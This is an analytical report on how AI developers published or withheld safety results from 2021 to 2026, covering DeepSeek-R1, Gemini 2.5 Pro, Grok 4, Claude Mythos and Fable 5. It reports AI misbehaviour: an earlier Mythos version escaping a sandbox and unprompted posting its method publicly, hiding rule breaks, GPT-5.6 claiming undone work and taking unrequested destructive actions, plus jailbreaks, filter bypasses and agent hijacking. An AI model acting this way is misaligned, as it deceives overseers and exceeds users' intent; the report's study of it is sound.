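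Most of these developers are private companies, so the study is better evidence about national models than about state ownership or funding. Of the two developers without documented safety measures, one is a national research centre and the other is a company. Both adapted someone else's model for a smaller language, and limited resources could explain the lack of documented measures just as well as public backing could.

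### Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework and tests

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute with government backing, shows that a state-linked organisation can speak publicly about risk. In 2025 it published a framework for managing severe AI risks with Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) then applied the framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral.

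For each risk, the laboratory considers where a model operates, who or what poses the threat, and which capabilities would make the harm possible. It then sets two limits. The "yellow line" is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the "red line", which marks an intolerable danger, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. Models below the yellow line are in the "green zone" and can be used routinely with monitoring.

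| Risk | Result for the models tested |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | None crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | None crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical harm | Yellow not ruled out for most |
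| Collusion between models | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory also reported that newer models had progressively lower safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. It tested only models available by 10 July 2025, so the results do not apply to the far stronger models of 2026.

The laboratory's concerns and some of its methods match those of Western evaluators. It used Inspect, software from the British AISI, for part of the testing. Clark, who had asked for counterexamples four years earlier, wrote in Import AI that the laboratory's areas of focus and results seemed similar to those of Western researchers, despite the different political systems.

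Shanghai AI Lab tested other developers' models and none of its own, which is the report's main limitation. It had less to lose from a bad result than a company testing a product it is about to sell. The report is good evidence that a state-backed Chinese institute can investigate severe risks and publish what it finds, but weaker evidence about how such an institute would treat its own releases. The lab still did more than many commercial developers. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, found that the country's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance matter rather than a research priority of their own.

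### What a state link predicts

The differences between PanGu-α and Shanghai AI Laboratory's report could have several causes. The two are four years apart, and the models of 2025 could do far more harm than an undertrained model from 2021. Comparisons within China over a shorter period are more useful, and in these the date seems to matter more than the type of developer. The M6 and PanGu-α papers, which did not discuss ethics, appeared in March and April 2021. The four models that Ding and Xiao name as examples of such discussion all appeared between October and December that year. Alibaba was involved in both the M6 paper and the later M6-10T paper, which did include warnings. But Ding and Xiao name only four of the 12, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

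The same state-sponsored laboratory could also behave differently from one project to the next. Peng Cheng Laboratory worked with Baidu on ERNIE 3.0 Titan, whose developers discussed carbon emissions and how to reduce them. BAAI helped develop GLM-130B, whose users were screened, but ran the WuDao platform without such screening. Private companies in China and the United States also released leading models without a safety report in 2025, so silence about risk is not unique to state-linked developers.

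State links were more closely associated with the choice of hardware. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's review (PanGu-α, Zidong Taichu and BaGuaLu) were clearly trained without Nvidia chips, and a state institute helped develop each one. BAAI, which is also state-linked, trained several models on Nvidia chips, but no purely private project in the sample reported using only Chinese processors.

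State-linked researchers also considered national interests when they thought about access. OpenAI did not offer its API in China, and a BAAI expert warned that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. He thought BAAI therefore had a duty to release its own models. OpenAI, by contrast, had presented limited access to GPT-2 as a precaution against misuse.

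## DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4: releases without a safety report in 2025

Between January and July 2025, four commercial developers released a major new language model without a safety report: the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek-R1), Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro), OpenAI (GPT-4.1) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok 4). By then, leading American companies usually published such a report with a new model. Three of the four developers later published safety results. DeepSeek released its model's weights, while the other three offered only hosted access.

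### What DeepSeek published in January

R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1, a leading closed model, in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. It also published R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and six smaller models it trained on R1's output.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that accompanied the model, describes the training method in detail, including a stage meant to make the model harmless, but does not report whether that stage worked. The first version of the paper has 22 pages and no safety evaluations, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The only measured effect of the safety training was a lower score on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. R1 scored 63.7 percent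 because it refused some of the questions, and DeepSeek estimated that it would have scored over 70 percent without the training.

Because the weights were public, other researchers could run the missing tests. In April, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reported that R1 gave harmful answers to a substantial share of unsafe requests and seemed much less safe than DeepSeek-V3, the company's earlier model without long reasoning. R1 was also good at writing jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on small models from Google and Meta that had received more safety training.

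### DeepSeek's own safety results

*Nature* published a revised version of the R1 paper in September 2025, about eight months after the model's release. This version comes with a safety report of about ten pages, in which DeepSeek acknowledges that sharing a model openly creates a risk of misuse.

DeepSeek tested R1 with and without the filter it uses on its own service. The filter compares each user's message with a list of risky keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with a list of 11 safety rules, and the service can then retract the answer. DeepSeek published these instructions so others could build a similar filter.

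For the main test, DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm, from age discrimination to drug trafficking, and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. GPT-4o classified each answer as safe, unsafe or a refusal. In a sample, its classifications matched human judgements more than 95 percent of the time. DeepSeek then combined the questions with jailbreak instructions drawn at random from a collection of 2,232.

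| Model | Unsafe answers, plain questions | Unsafe answers, with jailbreaks | Refusals, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 25.2% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 8.5% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 17.6% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| OpenAI o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% | 57.3% |

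These results confirm the outside researchers' April finding that R1 was less safe than V3. They also show that R1's safety under attack depended almost entirely on the filter, which mostly worked by refusing to answer. DeepSeek tested the American models as whole services, including any filters, so the fair comparison for users of DeepSeek's website is with the filtered R1. The first row applies to anyone running the downloaded weights.

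DeepSeek's summary describes R1 as exceptionally good at handling questions about crime, but its data support this only when the filter is on. With the filter, 6.6 percent of R1's answers in this category were unsafe. Without it, the figure was 28.9 percent, R1's second-worst result among the four broad categories of harm.

R1 with its filter averaged 95.0 percent on six public safety tests, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 94.6. Without the filter, its average fell to 85.9, the lowest in the comparison. The drop came entirely from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where the score fell from 89.3 to 35.0. DeepSeek attributed its poor result there to copyright, since R1 would, for example, write out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This makes the low score less alarming, but it does not explain the jailbreak results.

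DeepSeek also translated its questions into 50 languages and found no language in which R1 was especially unsafe. All these tests measured whether R1 would produce harmful answers. None was a dangerous-capability evaluation, so readers could not tell how useful those answers would be to an attacker.

### The American government's tests of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, published its tests of DeepSeek's models. It used 19 benchmarks to compare R1, R1-0528 (an updated version of R1) and the newer V3.1 with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Some of the benchmarks were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies.

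NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The evaluation also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions where an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) will come across them. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.

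CAISI's assignment was political. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American ones. But the jailbreak result is credible, because DeepSeek had measured something similar. Its figure for the unfiltered R1 was 85.9 percent, though it used different questions and an older version of the model.

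CAISI went on to test DeepSeek's later models, but its May 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used V4 as a comparison. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights without any added filter, while the American models ran with their filters on. It called its results a lower bound on the risk from open weights because it had not tried to remove the models' trained refusals.

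### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025, labelled "experimental". Two weeks later, it had still not published a safety report. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of promises Google had made to the American government and at international summits. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* objected that without a model card, nobody outside Google could know whether the company had tested the model's safety at all.

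Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The six-page card contained no dangerous-capability results, but in it Google promised to report on these soon. A fuller technical report was to follow once the whole Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. According to Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, Google publishes technical reports only for models that it considers past the experimental stage. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, called the information on safety testing "meager". Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

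The label "experimental" describes how finished a product is, not how many people can use it or what they can do with it. Google's reasoning makes more sense for a trial with a few hundred testers than for a model open to the public.

By 9 May, Google had added the dangerous-capability results to the card. Google's safety framework defines critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. It also sets lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks. In one set of hacking challenges, it solved 75 of 76 easy tasks, 10 of 13 medium ones and 1 of 13 hard ones. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

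Google said that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, had already made it confident that 2.5 would stay below the critical levels. It sets its alert thresholds low enough that if one model stays below them, the next should not reach a critical level before Google tests again. This assumes that capabilities grow fairly steadily. The assumption held in this case, since Gemini 2.5 Pro passed an alert threshold but no critical level. But anyone deciding in April whether to rely on the model could not have known that it had passed an alert threshold.

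In late August, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over the delay. Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and that the British AISI and other outside testers had examined the model, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). This answers the charge that nobody independent had checked the model, but not the complaint about publication, because the public does not see the results of private testing.

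### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and did not plan to publish a safety report for it. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). GPT-4.1 nonetheless beat some of OpenAI's existing models, particularly at programming.

When CyberScoop asked about the policy, OpenAI pointed to its safety framework, which focuses on severe harms. The framework covers new releases that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless OpenAI has addressed the risks of that threshold in an earlier report on its safeguards. OpenAI also cited a 2023 statement that it would prioritize safety testing for models more powerful than any then available in the industry.

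The available scores support OpenAI's description of GPT-4.1. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes figures that OpenAI had reported for its own models. GPT-4.1 scored 66.3 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, while OpenAI's o3 scored 83.3 percent. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6 percent and o3 scored 69.1 percent. OpenAI did publish a safety report for o3. If o3 could not help someone build a weapon, GPT-4.1 probably could not either.

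This argument works for severe risks but not for ordinary ones. A weaker model can be easier to jailbreak or more likely to do something its user did not ask for, and businesses that build products on it need to know that. "Frontier" also has no fixed meaning, so a developer that exempts models below the frontier decides for itself which ones need a report.

### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. That same week, an earlier version of Grok had posted racist and Nazi material on the social network X, which xAI blamed on the instructions it had given the chatbot. Willison (2025) pointed out on 10 July that Grok 4 did not have a model card. He thought xAI would have to do much better if it wanted developers to build on Grok.

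Researchers at rival companies were harsher. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called it "reckless" to launch the model without any documentation of safety testing. According to Futurism, Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that publishing a model or system card was customary and named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek as companies that did so, although DeepSeek's R1 still had no published safety results in July. Both worked for competitors, and OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a report three months earlier, but they were right that the model had launched without safety documentation.

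xAI's model card for Grok 4 has the date 20 August, six weeks after the release. A later comparison by the Future of Life Institute lists what it covers: tests of biological and chemical knowledge, hacking, deception, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For the hacking tests, xAI used the British AISI's software. But it did not place the model at any level of danger under a safety framework, so readers got scores without a judgement of what they meant.

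xAI did have numerical limits for deciding whether a model was safe enough to deploy. A model had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, dismisses both limits as nearly meaningless. The post objects that the limit on dishonesty is the same however capable a model is and whatever people use it for, and that xAI did not say whether it had met the limit on restricted requests. xAI also apparently added instructions against misuse to its chatbot only in late August, when the public had been using Grok 4 for weeks.

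### The four releases compared

| Model | Public access in 2025 | First safety results from the developer | Delay | Dangerous-capability results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January | September, about 10 pages | About 8 months | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April, 6 pages | 22 days | By 9 May |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April | No separate report planned | – | None planned |
| Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August, at least 6 pages | 6 weeks | 20 August |

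Late and missing reports therefore occurred in both the United States and China. Four releases are too few to show in which country they are more common. The Chinese developer took the longest to publish, and an American developer was the only one that planned no report. The reports that were eventually published also differed in content. Google judged its results against its own danger levels, xAI gave results without such a judgement, and DeepSeek tested only what its model would say.

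A delay in safety reporting matters more for open weights, because the developer cannot recall them. DeepSeek advised using a filter eight months after people started downloading R1. But outsiders could run their own tests, and *Thoughtology* reported its results five months before DeepSeek published its own.

Delays are also hard to work out later. Google DeepMind's list of its model cards, *Model cards*, gives the date each card was last updated. Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 came out several months apart in 2024, but their cards are both dated 25 February 2025.

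The practice continued into 2026. SpaceXAI, which now develops Grok, released Grok 4.5 on 9 July 2026 and Grok 4.6 on 12 August, both without a model card, according to Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026). By Forkast's measure, Grok 4.6 was about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model, so SpaceXAI could not easily have argued that it was behind the frontier. By contrast, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.6. According to Forkast, the card reported that the model had claimed to have done work it had not done, taken destructive actions that nobody had asked for, and gone beyond what users intended when it worked on its own.

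### Why page counts mislead

In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted the pages in the main document for each company's leading model, and the pages within it on different kinds of testing.

| Main document for | Total pages | Ordinary safety tests | Severe-risk tests | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 122 | 10.5 | 36 | 2 |
| OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 31.5 | 7 | 16 | 5 |
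| DeepSeek-R1, first version | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.5 | 2 | 1 | None listed |
| GLM-4 | 12.5 | 1 | 0 | None listed |

xAI had no comparable document for Grok 3, the model it offered at the time. Among the others, R1's paper was the third longest and had nothing on safety testing. The Claude report was almost four times as long as OpenAI's but had less than half as many pages on outside testing. Anthropic used another 29 pages for an assessment of the models' alignment, including whether they deceived users or pursued hidden goals.

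Companies also divide their material between documents differently, so the page count of the main document leaves out what they publish elsewhere. Anthropic described its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in a separate 25-page report. Google detailed its tests for deceptive behaviour in a 45-page paper, and OpenAI reports some results on a web page that it keeps updating.

Some of the safety statements that developers published also contained very little information. Meta reported that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, but it gave no results. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro's text answers broke Google's safety rules less often than those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 8.6 percentage points in the May version. It did not give the rate for either model, so a reader cannot tell whether violations had become rare or were still common.

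A developer's choice of tests can matter more than how fully it reports them. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for V4, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI used benchmarks it had fixed in advance, some of them not public, and placed V4 level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Developers want high scores on capability tests like these. They have the opposite incentive in a safety report, where a long list of easy tests can make a model look safer than a few hard ones would.

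## Claude Mythos, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6.1 Astra: models withheld or withdrawn in 2026

DeepSeek, Google and xAI published safety results weeks or months after releasing a model. In April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page system card with safety results for Claude Mythos Preview, but gave the model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model without putting the model on sale.

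Developers withdrew or withheld two more leading models later that year. In June, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 for all users after an order from the American government. In September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests.

### Mythos Preview and its partners

Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes its hacking ability to its broader skill with code, since a model that can understand and change complex software can also find flaws in it. In Anthropic's tests, the model found zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. In many cases it also wrote working code to exploit them, with little human guidance.

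Defenders need to find the same flaws to repair them, and Anthropic aims to give them a head start through Project Glasswing. Its eleven outside launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic added more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The terms of access limit partners to cybersecurity work. Anthropic monitors their requests but does not block risky ones, because a filter that stopped attackers from writing exploits would also stop the partners from testing their own systems.

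Anthropic states in a footnote to its system card for Mythos Preview that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require it to withhold the model. Under the framework, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. That assessment did not cover cyberattacks, the main reason for withholding the model. Nobody could have predicted the decision from the framework alone, and the framework would not have prevented Anthropic from reversing it.

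The system card also describes troubling behaviour by earlier versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to escape from an isolated computer and send the researcher a message. The model did both, then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, earlier versions broke a rule and then tried to hide it. Anthropic admits it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let its staff use them.

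Anthropic found no such severe cases in the final version, which it calls its best-aligned model so far. It also thinks this version probably poses a greater alignment risk than any earlier release, because people give a more capable model harder tasks and supervise it less. But Anthropic did not give this risk as its main reason for withholding the model.

### Tests of the model's hacking ability

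In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview did much better than Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce known flaws in real open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 67 percent. On another public test, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges in each of ten attempts, so that test is no longer useful for comparing the strongest models.

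Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview could turn known crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts, while Mythos Preview did it very reliably. Almost all of its successes depended on the same two flaws, which Firefox's maker, Mozilla, had already fixed. The test left out some of the browser's normal defences, so a successful attack would not have been enough to take over a real user's computer.

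The best independent evidence is the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. On expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. In the institute's network attack simulation, "The Last Ones", the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

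Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. A newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts in May, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). Neither simulation has active defenders or a penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

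### The charge that the announcement was publicity

Several critics thought that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. In *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) argued that many smaller models were just as capable. In *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, pointed to the missing browser defences and called the model only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, likewise concluded from the CyberGym scores that the improvement was incremental, but added that it was hard to judge how much better the model was while Anthropic kept it private.

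Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's announcement of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* reports that he compared it to building a bomb and then selling bomb shelters to chosen customers. He accepted that some of the safety concerns were real. OpenAI is Anthropic's main competitor and sold its own models to many of the same customers.

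Other experts took the announcement seriously. Alex Stamos, an executive at the cybersecurity company Corridor, told Platformer in *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that Project Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". The article's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic and said this was one reason he had sought outside opinions. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz contrasted the decision with OpenAI's more general precaution over GPT-2, since Anthropic could name a specific harm: attackers would get a large supply of zero-days for almost all important software.

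AISI's results are the best evidence on this dispute, since the institute has no model to sell. They contradict Schneier's claim, at least for long attacks, because no smaller model had finished the simulation. Marcus was right that the tests were easier than reality. The gain from 16 steps to 22 understates Mythos Preview's advantage, because an attacker needs to complete the whole chain and only Mythos Preview did. Its lead was short-lived. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that by May, AISI had found both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 well ahead of its forecast. The institute had already cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capabilities from eight months to 4.7.

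In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. The release followed the plan in the April system card, which said that the findings would inform the release of later models and that Anthropic planned to block the most dangerous requests in them. Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, instead took the short gap as proof that the company had "played the media", and noted that some of its leaders had worked on the GPT-2 announcement at OpenAI.

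### The executive order of 2 June

A week before that release, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order the administration's first direct involvement in testing leading models before release.

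The order applies to "covered frontier models", which the government identifies by their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Agencies had 60 days to develop classified tests of this ability and set a threshold. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is covered. Because the tests are classified, a developer may need to ask the government whether its model is covered. The order does not mention biological weapons or models that act beyond their instructions.

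The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. It lets a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. A public release may come later. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

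The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. It also leaves intact the powers that agencies already have under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used existing law to require a licence.

### Fable 5, from release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's system card describes Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk tasks. Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted, and only a small number of trusted partners could use it. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the system passed requests to Fable 5 about certain topics in hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. It did the same with certain requests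 that could help someone train a rival model on Fable 5's answers.

These safeguards depend partly on filter programs called classifiers. Anthropic set the cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the filter would still not reach anything dangerous. This frustrated users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was also criticized for downgrading certain requests without making this clear, and that it changed course within two days.

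The filters could be bypassed. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses), wrote that his colleagues developed a jailbreak within hours of getting access. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the jailbreak first worked on single questions and, after two more days, sometimes worked on multi-step tasks. Davies called this "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Both statements can be true, but Anthropic's leaves out how far AISI had got.

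Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, had found another way past the filters. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the government. On Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It forbade the company to give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, including people in the United States and Anthropic employees. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

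Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in that time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 within hours because it hosted the model itself and had not published the weights.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

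Lutnick wrote that there was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, as Karen Freifeld of Reuters reported from a copy of the letter. He did not say what evidence he based this on. The government did not publish the letter.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) called the action a misunderstanding. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a program and fix its flaws. It said that no safeguard in the industry could stop every jailbreak, and that applying this standard to all companies would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent procedure.

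Anthropic later tested whether finding the flaws described in Amazon's report required a model as strong as Fable 5. Several weaker models found the same flaws, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. All eight models it tested on the single exploit could reproduce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. These results are strong evidence that this jailbreak gave attackers little new capability. They do not show what a better jailbreak would have unlocked, and AISI's quick progress was a reason to take the possibility of one seriously.

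### The legal basis

The directive was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never one this broad.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when goods or technology might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

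Mayer Brown saw several problems with using export rules this way. The department appeared to treat the model itself as controlled technology, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although its own advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote access to software generally was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had it. The department had also turned a regulation about particular countries into a ban on every foreign national. The firm did accept that public reports of the models' offensive capabilities gave the stated risk a factual basis.

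Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. The *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) asked for the evidence and questioned whether the department had consulted other agencies as required. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

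Just Security also asked why the order applied only to Anthropic. The Department of War had designated the company a supply chain risk in February, and some observers suspected that the government was targeting it. The government could have addressed this suspicion by saying which capabilities or weaknesses would lead it to treat other developers the same way.

### The lifting of the controls

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back online the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of what had changed.

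Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised to notify users whenever it blocked a request and passed it to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the new classifier alone may not explain why the government changed its mind.

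The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, quick reports of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much skill it takes to use and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, Amazon's technique would score low on at least the first criterion.

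Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Four weeks earlier, the president's order had disclaimed any requirement for government approval before release. In practice, the government had decided when the public could use at least this one model.

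### OpenAI's Sol

On the day that Lutnick let some partners use Mythos 5 again, another American developer announced a restricted release of its next generation of models. It had shown the government what the models could do and, at the government's request, would first offer them only to a "small group of trusted partners", whose names it shared with the government. The developer called this a "short-term step" and expected to make the models more widely available within weeks.

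Mayer Brown quotes this announcement without naming the company. The developer was probably OpenAI and the model GPT-5.6 Sol, since GPT-5.5 was the newest OpenAI model in Anthropic's June tests and rivals were comparing their models with GPT-5.6 Sol by August. If so, Sol was subject to a request, not an export-control directive like the one for Fable 5.

Whoever the developer was, the restriction was voluntary only in a limited sense. The agencies were still designing the arrangement in the executive order, and the directive against Anthropic was still partly in force. A company about to release a comparable model had just seen how officials could respond if they became alarmed after a launch.

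### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Amelia Glaese, one of its research vice presidents, said the company had taken particular care to keep the model from going beyond what users intended, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which could do longer tasks with less help. On 28 September, the company announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra.

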